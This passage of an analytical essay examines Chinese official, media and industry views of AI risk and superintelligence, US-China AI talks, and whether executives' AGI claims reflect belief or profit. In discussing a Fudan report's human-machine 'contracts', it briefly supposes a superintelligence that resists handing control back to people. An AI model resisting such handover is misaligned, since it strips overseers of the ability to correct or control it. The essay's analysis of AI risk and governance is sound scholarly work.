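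The security agencies also kept to their own list of AI risks after the *Qiushi* article. Fu Xiaoqiang leads the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the intelligence services. In late November he wrote about AI on the front page of *Study Times*, the Central Party School's newspaper. According to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), the risks he listed were deepfakes, "cognitive manipulation" and biased algorithms, which he thought could damage social trust and interfere with state decisions. He wanted a national network that would use AI to detect threats in real time, and stronger central Party leadership over security. He also told officials to prepare for the worst, which he described as a cyberattack or a false story setting off a chain reaction through the economy.

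Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, argues that China's pursuit of AI can't be separated from the need to preserve Party control. This explains Chen and Fu well. It also suggests why the Party might come to take superintelligence seriously, since a machine nobody could control would threaten the Party along with everyone else.

### American warnings and the call to slow down

Chinese media covered American fears about AI extensively in September 2026. On 10 September, Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper, relayed a report that three Anthropic researchers thought out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the Chinese version, which the website of Guangming Daily, another state newspaper, had republished.

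The same day, *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026), from the Shanghai news site 观察者网, summarised an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, on AI as an alien kind of mind. The summary's tone is, if anything, more alarmed than that of most American coverage. It says humanity may well be losing its understanding and control of AI, and stresses Pachocki's admission that no laboratory had solved how to monitor and align such systems.

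The official tone changed after Dario Amodei of Anthropic paired a warning about AI with a proposal. On 12 September he called for the industry to slow frontier AI development. He also wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger" and that the United States should keep its chip controls and other measures to slow China, Mint reports. Two days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War strategy to hold back a rival.

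A simple example shows why Amodei links the two parts of his proposal and why Beijing distrusts them. Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead. If they halve their pace and Chinese companies don't, China catches up in 24 months, because the Americans make only 12 months' worth of progress in that time. If both sides halve their pace, the American lead in ability never shrinks, and China needs 24 months to reach today's American level. An American who worries about a Chinese lead therefore has a reason to want the second arrangement, but to a Chinese official it would look like a promise to stay behind.

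This is a reasonable objection to the terms of the proposal, but it has no bearing on whether frontier AI is dangerous. According to Mint, the spokesman's answer was about American motives. Huang Weiman notes in a 联合早报 column that some Chinese commentators also framed the argument about speed as part of a "new AI Cold War". In that frame, anyone in China who favours a slower pace risks sounding like a supporter of American export controls. Zeng made his case in January, before that was much of a problem.

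People at Chinese laboratories have a simpler reason not to slow down. Some engineers told the Wall Street Journal that their models still trailed American ones by months or more, so an existential threat seemed distant. Qian suggested to the newspaper that Americans might be more worried because they see more dangerous systems. She added that Chinese researchers don't have the same habit of studying AI's effects on society. If she is right about the first point, Chinese concern should grow as Chinese models improve. Mythos, which can find security flaws automatically, alarmed officials in Beijing, who then pushed Chinese companies to match it.

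In late November, Global Times was still presenting anxiety about AI as an American problem. Its article *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* attacked a New York Times opinion article that had predicted China would panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies. The newspaper claimed that public discussion in China was "notably more clear-eyed", and cited AI Plus as evidence of a steady course. It didn't mention that *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, had warned of a threat to human survival earlier that month. *Qiushi* is a much better guide to the Party's thinking than Global Times, an English-language newspaper that argues with foreign critics.

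### One dialogue with two names

Trump and Xi agreed to talks on AI when they met in Washington in September 2026. On 25 September the American side announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The American side said both countries had agreed to the term, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement the next day, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term "super intelligence" but did not adopt it.

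Four days after the announcement, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their word for all AI. In his vocabulary, the two names for the dialogue mean the same thing, so they don't necessarily show that Washington wanted to discuss machines beyond human ability while Beijing wanted to discuss only ordinary AI. The double meaning has also caused trouble for American publications. When a Meta executive posted that superintelligence was arriving, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* had to explain that he meant AI far beyond the best human minds and was not using the president's new word for AI.

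Beijing also had a linguistic reason to avoid the American name. Chinese readers would take the obvious translation, 超级智能, to mean superintelligence in the strong sense. Using it in a diplomatic statement would have suggested that the government had adopted a goal or a fear that appears in none of its main policy documents. By using "AI", the government committed itself to nothing new and could still discuss loss of control, as Xi, the regulator and *Qiushi* had all done without the word "superintelligence".

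The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, three days after the *Qiushi* article. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "some joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs reports that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

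Trump's phrase describes an intention, and neither government explained what the guardrails would be or which systems they would cover. Bessent's point is more specific and has a precedent in the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. If China confirmed Bessent's version, it would considerably extend that agreement, because "military decisions" covers far more than nuclear launches. It would apply to existing targeting software as much as to any future superintelligence.

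## Whether the statements express belief, commercial interest or both

Alibaba sells cloud computing, so Eddie Wu had a commercial reason to predict superintelligence whether or not he believed in it. Most executives who talk about AGI are in a similar position. Outsiders can't observe what an executive believes, and people who have tried to infer it from speeches, share prices and company behaviour disagree.

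### Two readings of Wu's speech

Afra Wang, the columnist who signs herself Afra, thinks the speech marked a real change. Her argument, which she makes at greater length in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), runs roughly as follows:

1. After 2020, the heads of big Chinese technology companies stopped talking about grand visions of the future.
2. Wu was reserved even by that standard, and rarely spoke in public.
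3. He nonetheless gave a keynote about superintelligence.
4. Therefore something had changed in how Chinese companies think about the future.

She has good evidence for the first premise. After Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma criticised China's regulatory system in a 2020 speech, the authorities stopped the share offering of Ant, Alibaba's payments affiliate. Regulators later fined the ride-hailing company Didi $1.2 billion. The head of the delivery company Meituan drew scrutiny for posting a Tang dynasty poem that some people read as criticism of the state.

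But these examples suggest that executives kept quiet out of fear. An executive who expected superintelligence in 2021 had good reason not to say so, and if he said so in 2025, the risk of speaking may have changed more than his opinion. Afra herself describes a wave of national confidence after DeepSeek's success. Her evidence therefore supports a change in what executives say better than a change in what they believe. She may not want to claim much more than that, since she compares Wu to a beginner playing the part of Kevin Kelly, an American writer known for sweeping ideas about technology.

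Jordan Schneider, who founded ChinaTalk and published Afra's column there, also thought Wu seemed sincere, but he argues in his introduction to the column that money probably explains more than belief does. Investors around the world were rewarding companies for spending on AI. Alibaba had a growing cloud business and one of China's best research teams, so its claims were plausible. Its leaders therefore had a strong financial incentive to present it as the Chinese company most committed to AGI.

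Tencent and Baidu had much the same incentive, since both sell cloud services and develop AI models, yet neither built a public roadmap around superintelligence. The incentive explains why a speech like Wu's would be good for business, but not fully why Wu was the one who gave it. Wu might have spoken out of belief, or Alibaba might simply have had more computing power to sell.

Afra and Schneider could both be right, because people often say things that they believe and that also make them money. The two readings differ on what Wu would have done if one of the motives had been missing. If he would have given the same speech without believing it, the speech is very weak evidence of his beliefs.

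### The market's reaction

Alibaba's shares in Hong Kong rose by about 9% on the day of the speech. Schneider attributes the rise to growth in the cloud business and Wu's repeated commitment to AI spending. Alibaba also released a new flagship model and announced a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise, if any, came from the roadmap to superintelligence.

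Even a perfect measurement of the roadmap's effect on the share price wouldn't settle Wu's motive. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows why:

odds of belief after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if he believes) ÷ P(evidence if he doesn't)

Investors would hear the same speech whether or not Wu believed it. If a 9% rise in the share price was equally likely in both cases, it is not evidence of whether he was sincere. The rise also came after Wu had decided what to say. Proof that he expected it would not show he was insincere, because a sincere chief executive would probably have expected it too.

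The formula also shows why giving up a profitable product to work on AGI is better evidence of belief than a speech. Suppose, using made-up percentages, that 60% of executives who believe in superintelligence would give a speech about it, and so would 40% of those who don't. The speech multiplies the odds of belief by only 1.5. If 30% of believers would give up the product, but only 5% of the others would, giving it up multiplies the odds by six. Liang Wenfeng's account of giving up video generation to concentrate on AGI is closer to the second case, though it comes from the leaked transcript.

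### AGI as a business word

Afra uses the phrase "faith gap" for people in China who constantly talk about AGI without believing in it. In *Topology of "China AI"*, she interviews an engineer at a large Chinese technology company, whom she calls H, and suggests that founders talk about AGI because it brings prestige and government subsidies. H agreed, and could think of only one person in the industry, Liang, who was truly committed to AGI.

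H's reason was that Liang's belief affects how DeepSeek designs its models. Liang is certain that AGI must be "sparse", meaning that only a small part of the system works on any one problem, as in the human brain. According to H, DeepSeek's main design choices follow from this idea. Such choices are better evidence of belief than a slogan, but sparse models also need less computing power, so a company short of chips might choose the same design even if its founder had no interest in AGI.

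Afra also spent five weeks in China shortly before Wu's speech. She saw an air conditioner sold as "DeepSeek AI" although it looked like any other, and a "smart mirror" that checked whether visitors had put on their sunscreen evenly. A professor at the Shanghai Innovation Institute dismissed the vast, half-empty "AI Town" around him as "just real estate". But the same institute later helped to build ASI-Evolve, the system that searches for better model designs, which suggests that a project can attract people who want subsidies or property and still employ serious researchers.

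Qian's study of "Way to AGI", a collaborative Chinese website, is the most detailed look at AGI as a business term. Volunteers started the site in April 2023 on Feishu, ByteDance's document-sharing platform. Qian examined its reading lists, beginners' courses, contests and articles to see how much of the material was about AGI.

| What Qian examined | Total | About AGI |
|---|---|---|
| quotations chosen for a ranking of AI leaders | 26 | 2 |
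| recommended foreign sources | 129 | 3, or perhaps 5 |
| documents on the site | hundreds | 2 articles |

She had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, do the first analysis of the foreign sources and checked some of it herself. Her estimates of what the others cover are therefore approximate, but the pattern is clear. Beginners learn to build a simple chatbot, enter it in contests and look for ways to sell it, while some of the experts who help them for free later offer courses costing up to 5,000 yuan (about $700). The web page for a contest that Zhipu co-hosted with the site's help in 2025 didn't mention AGI. The community also started a database of research papers on AI agents in mid-2023 but had abandoned it by December.

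Qian's study is good evidence that "AGI" attracts people who want to make money from AI, but it provides much less evidence about the people who run laboratories. The site includes Liang in its ranking but quotes him only on open-source software, so someone who knew him only from the site would not know that he wanted to build AGI.

### Who is "AGI-pilled"

Ten days before Wu's speech, The Wire China published *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025), whose headline stated the usual view at the time. The article contrasted China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. By late 2026, specialists were more divided.

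Martin Chorzempa thinks Chinese firms are more AGI-pilled than most people believe, and he told Thompson that the same is true of recursive self-improvement (RSI). He cites earnings calls in which companies talk about trying to unleash it. These calls are weak evidence of sincere belief because the audience is investors and analysts. They are better evidence of what Chinese companies think investors want to hear. Still, discussing RSI with investors at all is a change from the years of silence Afra describes.

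Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that AGI has always been the "anchor" for how Americans see AI. When a model solves a famous mathematics problem, Americans ask whether AGI is close. He thinks China's political leaders look at new evidence without that conclusion already in mind. His view is compatible with Chorzempa's, which was about companies, because a government can treat AI as one useful technology among several while a company under its rule tries to build AGI.

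Jacques Thibodeau (jacquesthibs) has the impression that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled". He suspects this affects how they think about risk, and adds that opinion could change quickly. He doesn't define the terms in his summary, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Three AI Pills* does. An AGI-pilled person expects AI to do many more things than it can now, while an ASI-pilled person expects it to do almost everything better than people can, within our natural lifetimes.

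Even Wu may not be ASI-pilled by these definitions. He made superintelligence the final stage of his roadmap, but six weeks later he said that surpassing humans was far in the future, which could mean 20 years or 100. A company can therefore use the term "superintelligence" without expecting it to arrive in the lifetime of anyone now alive.

Thibodeau's distinction also removes part of the disagreement between Afra and Chorzempa. When Afra told H that few people in China believe in AGI, she explained that she meant superintelligence. Someone can doubt superintelligence and still expect human-level AI. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) makes the two harder to separate, since a machine that keeps improving itself might not stop at human level. But an engineer may see RSI as little more than a way to automate part of the job, and Thibodeau reports that Yao Shunyu of Tencent calls it "a very plain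 idea".

Some of the best evidence of belief is a blog post of 13 September 2026 by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, on how people might live alongside AI with superhuman abilities. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* translates parts of it. Liu writes kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip, and he expected AI to write them as well as he could within six months to a year. He thought society might become communist or resemble the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, where a few companies control the most advanced technology. He kept working because he thought other companies' AI would end his career even if he stopped.

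Liu had little to gain from saying publicly that his own skill would soon be worthless. His post does contain some promotion, since he also argues that DeepSeek's open models are better for humanity than Anthropic's closed ones, and he speaks only for himself. But the post is hard to reconcile with a general "faith gap", and it suggests that at least one person at a leading Chinese laboratory thinks seriously about machines that exceed human ability.

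### Philosophers in Shanghai

Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, thinks that focusing too much on the industry's motives misdirects the discussion. In *Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas*, Yang (2026) agrees that companies are using the media to build up visions of superintelligence. Other scholars have called these visions a new kind of talk or a form of entertainment, and have pointed out the harm they might do. Yang objects that people who stop at these criticisms overlook what superintelligence would mean for human existence.

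He has a point, because a claim can be true even when the person making it profits from it. Drug companies profit from saying that their drugs work, and many of them do. Motives still matter when the company's word is most of the evidence, as it is for Alibaba's claim that Qwen has begun to improve itself. They matter less for Yang's subject, since philosophers can discuss what a superintelligence would mean without trusting anyone's forecast.

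Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, take up that subject at length. Fudan released their report at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. It rejects three common assumptions about AI:

- narrow AI, AGI and ASI are stages of one continuous process
- levels of ability, such as Google DeepMind's, are an adequate way to classify AI
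- AI is a tool

Wu's roadmap assumes that each stage of AI grows out of the one before. Yang and colleagues think ASI would break with earlier AI and be a new kind of subject that changes how people live. They use the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk's idea of "spheres" to argue that the main risk comes from inside the shared life of people and machines. For example, a woman who asks an AI for advice every day for ten years might lose the ability to make decisions without it, even though nobody has attacked her and the AI hasn't malfunctioned.

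The proposed remedy is a set of ethical "contracts" between people and machines. Software would watch for conflicts, suspend the ones it couldn't resolve and pass them to people. It would use a four-valued logic, which usually means that a statement can be true, false, both or neither. For example, a patient might tell a care robot to keep a fall secret while the hospital's rules require the robot to report it. "The robot should report the fall" would then be both true and false, and a person would have to decide. This could work for a care robot, but it depends on the machine handing over control when the contract says it should, which would be hard to ensure with a superintelligence that resisted.

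The report is better evidence that Chinese scholars take superintelligence seriously than that it is near, since it starts from the premise that ASI is becoming a real-world problem. Yang's group published a report on superintelligence in April 2025, five months before Wu's speech, so Chinese interest in the subject didn't begin with a company that sells cloud services. The academic work isn't completely separate from industry, though. CGAIG's *"Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI" Officially Released* (2026), the announcement from the Fudan centre behind the report, describes a companion volume that develops a slogan from Tencent's research institute, "reassure the public and empower humanity".

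### The same test for American companies

Schneider's argument about Wu also applies to Sam Altman. In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was starting to aim beyond AGI to superintelligence, and less than three months later the company announced a $40 billion funding round. Anyone who discounts Wu's roadmap because investors rewarded it should also discount Altman's post.

American companies have also profited from talking about China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how they used the idea of a race to argue for looser regulation and closer ties with the military. The day after attending President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the training-data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". He stood to gain from more government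 spending on AI. Transformer describes some of the people promoting the idea of a race as true believers and others as wanting contracts, weaker rules or investment returns.

By November 2026 Wang was Meta's chief AI officer. Common Dreams reports that he wrote that superintelligence was arriving, that people might lose control of it, and that he wanted the industry to leave its "default path". This looks more sincere than the advertisement because it gave Meta's critics an argument for regulating the company, and a member of Congress promptly used it to call for a ban on superintelligence. But Wang was also telling investors and potential recruits that Meta was working on the most important technology in the world. And he asked the whole industry to change course, which commits Meta to less than a promise to do so alone would.

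Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is stronger evidence. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) quotes his claim that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt". Coxon said that executives and senior researchers often sound calmer in the press than in private. If he is right, some American companies understate their beliefs in public, which is the opposite of what we would expect if their statements were promotional.

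His resignation is good evidence of what he believes, though his account of his colleagues is second-hand. But Evan Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which suggests he was not trying to promote the company.

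People in the West also believed in AGI before there was much money in it. Afra cites Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* on the founders of DeepMind, which started in 2010. One of them, Demis Hassabis, wanted to go down in history for fundamental discoveries about the universe. Schneider told Thompson that many people building AI in America grew up on science fiction about life after AGI, such as the novels of Iain M. Banks. This makes it hard to explain everything American companies say as a sales pitch, though it doesn't make any predicted date more credible.

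Executives in the two countries also face different social pressures. Afra thinks Silicon Valley has made believing in AGI a sign of belonging, and notes that Mark Zuckerberg uses the vision to recruit. An American executive who talks about superintelligence is doing what his colleagues expect. Chinese executives had spent years avoiding such talk, so the same words from them may be somewhat better evidence of belief. Subsidies for anything with "AGI" in its name weaken that evidence, because they give companies a commercial reason to use the term.

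### Evidence that would separate belief from promotion

Total spending is a bad test of whether a company believes its statements about superintelligence, because data centres can make money whether or not AI passes human level. The share of its computing power that a company uses for research is a better test. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. If an American company has 160 units and uses half for research, while a Chinese company has 10 and uses 80%, the American company uses ten times as much computing power for research (80 units against 8), but the Chinese company gives up a larger share of what it has.

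The share of computing power that a company uses for research may not show what it believes. Lin Junyang of Alibaba said that Chinese companies use most of their computing power to serve customers, but a company that needs the income may have no choice. Research can also serve commercial interests, since most research on new models leads to better products. The most informative evidence would be how much a company spends on problems that may not produce income for many years, such as continual learning, and whether it keeps spending when revenue falls.

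The size of a research team also reveals little about whether the company believes its own statements, since the team may be working on a chatbot due next month. It would help to know how many researchers work on long-term problems and whether managers move them to products when a competitor gets ahead. Team names are less helpful, because a company can add "AGI" or "superintelligence" to a name without changing the team's work.

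Safety planning should be a good test of belief, because someone who expects to build a machine smarter than people has a reason to ask how to control it. But announcements alone aren't enough to show belief. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence, and it disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. A plan is more convincing if it specifies which test results would stop training and gives someone the authority to act on them.

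A company without such a plan may still be sincere. Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and think they can piggyback on American work on alignment and security. That strategy would be risky, but a company could follow it while fully expecting AGI. The lack of a plan is therefore stronger evidence against belief when a company says it expects to reach superintelligence first.

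It is already easy to compare what an executive says to different audiences. If Wu used superintelligence mainly to impress investors, he should mention it most when he talks to them, but the published report of his November 2026 earnings call doesn't mention it. This is weak evidence against a purely commercial motive, since a short news report may have left things out and investors also watch his keynotes.

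Alibaba's spending offers a more specific test. Wu argued that AI can't fully surpass people without raw data from the physical world. If he believes that, Alibaba should be paying for sensors, robots and access to factory data on a scale that its cloud business alone wouldn't justify. The self-improvement experiments Alibaba presented in 2026 used data that was already digital.
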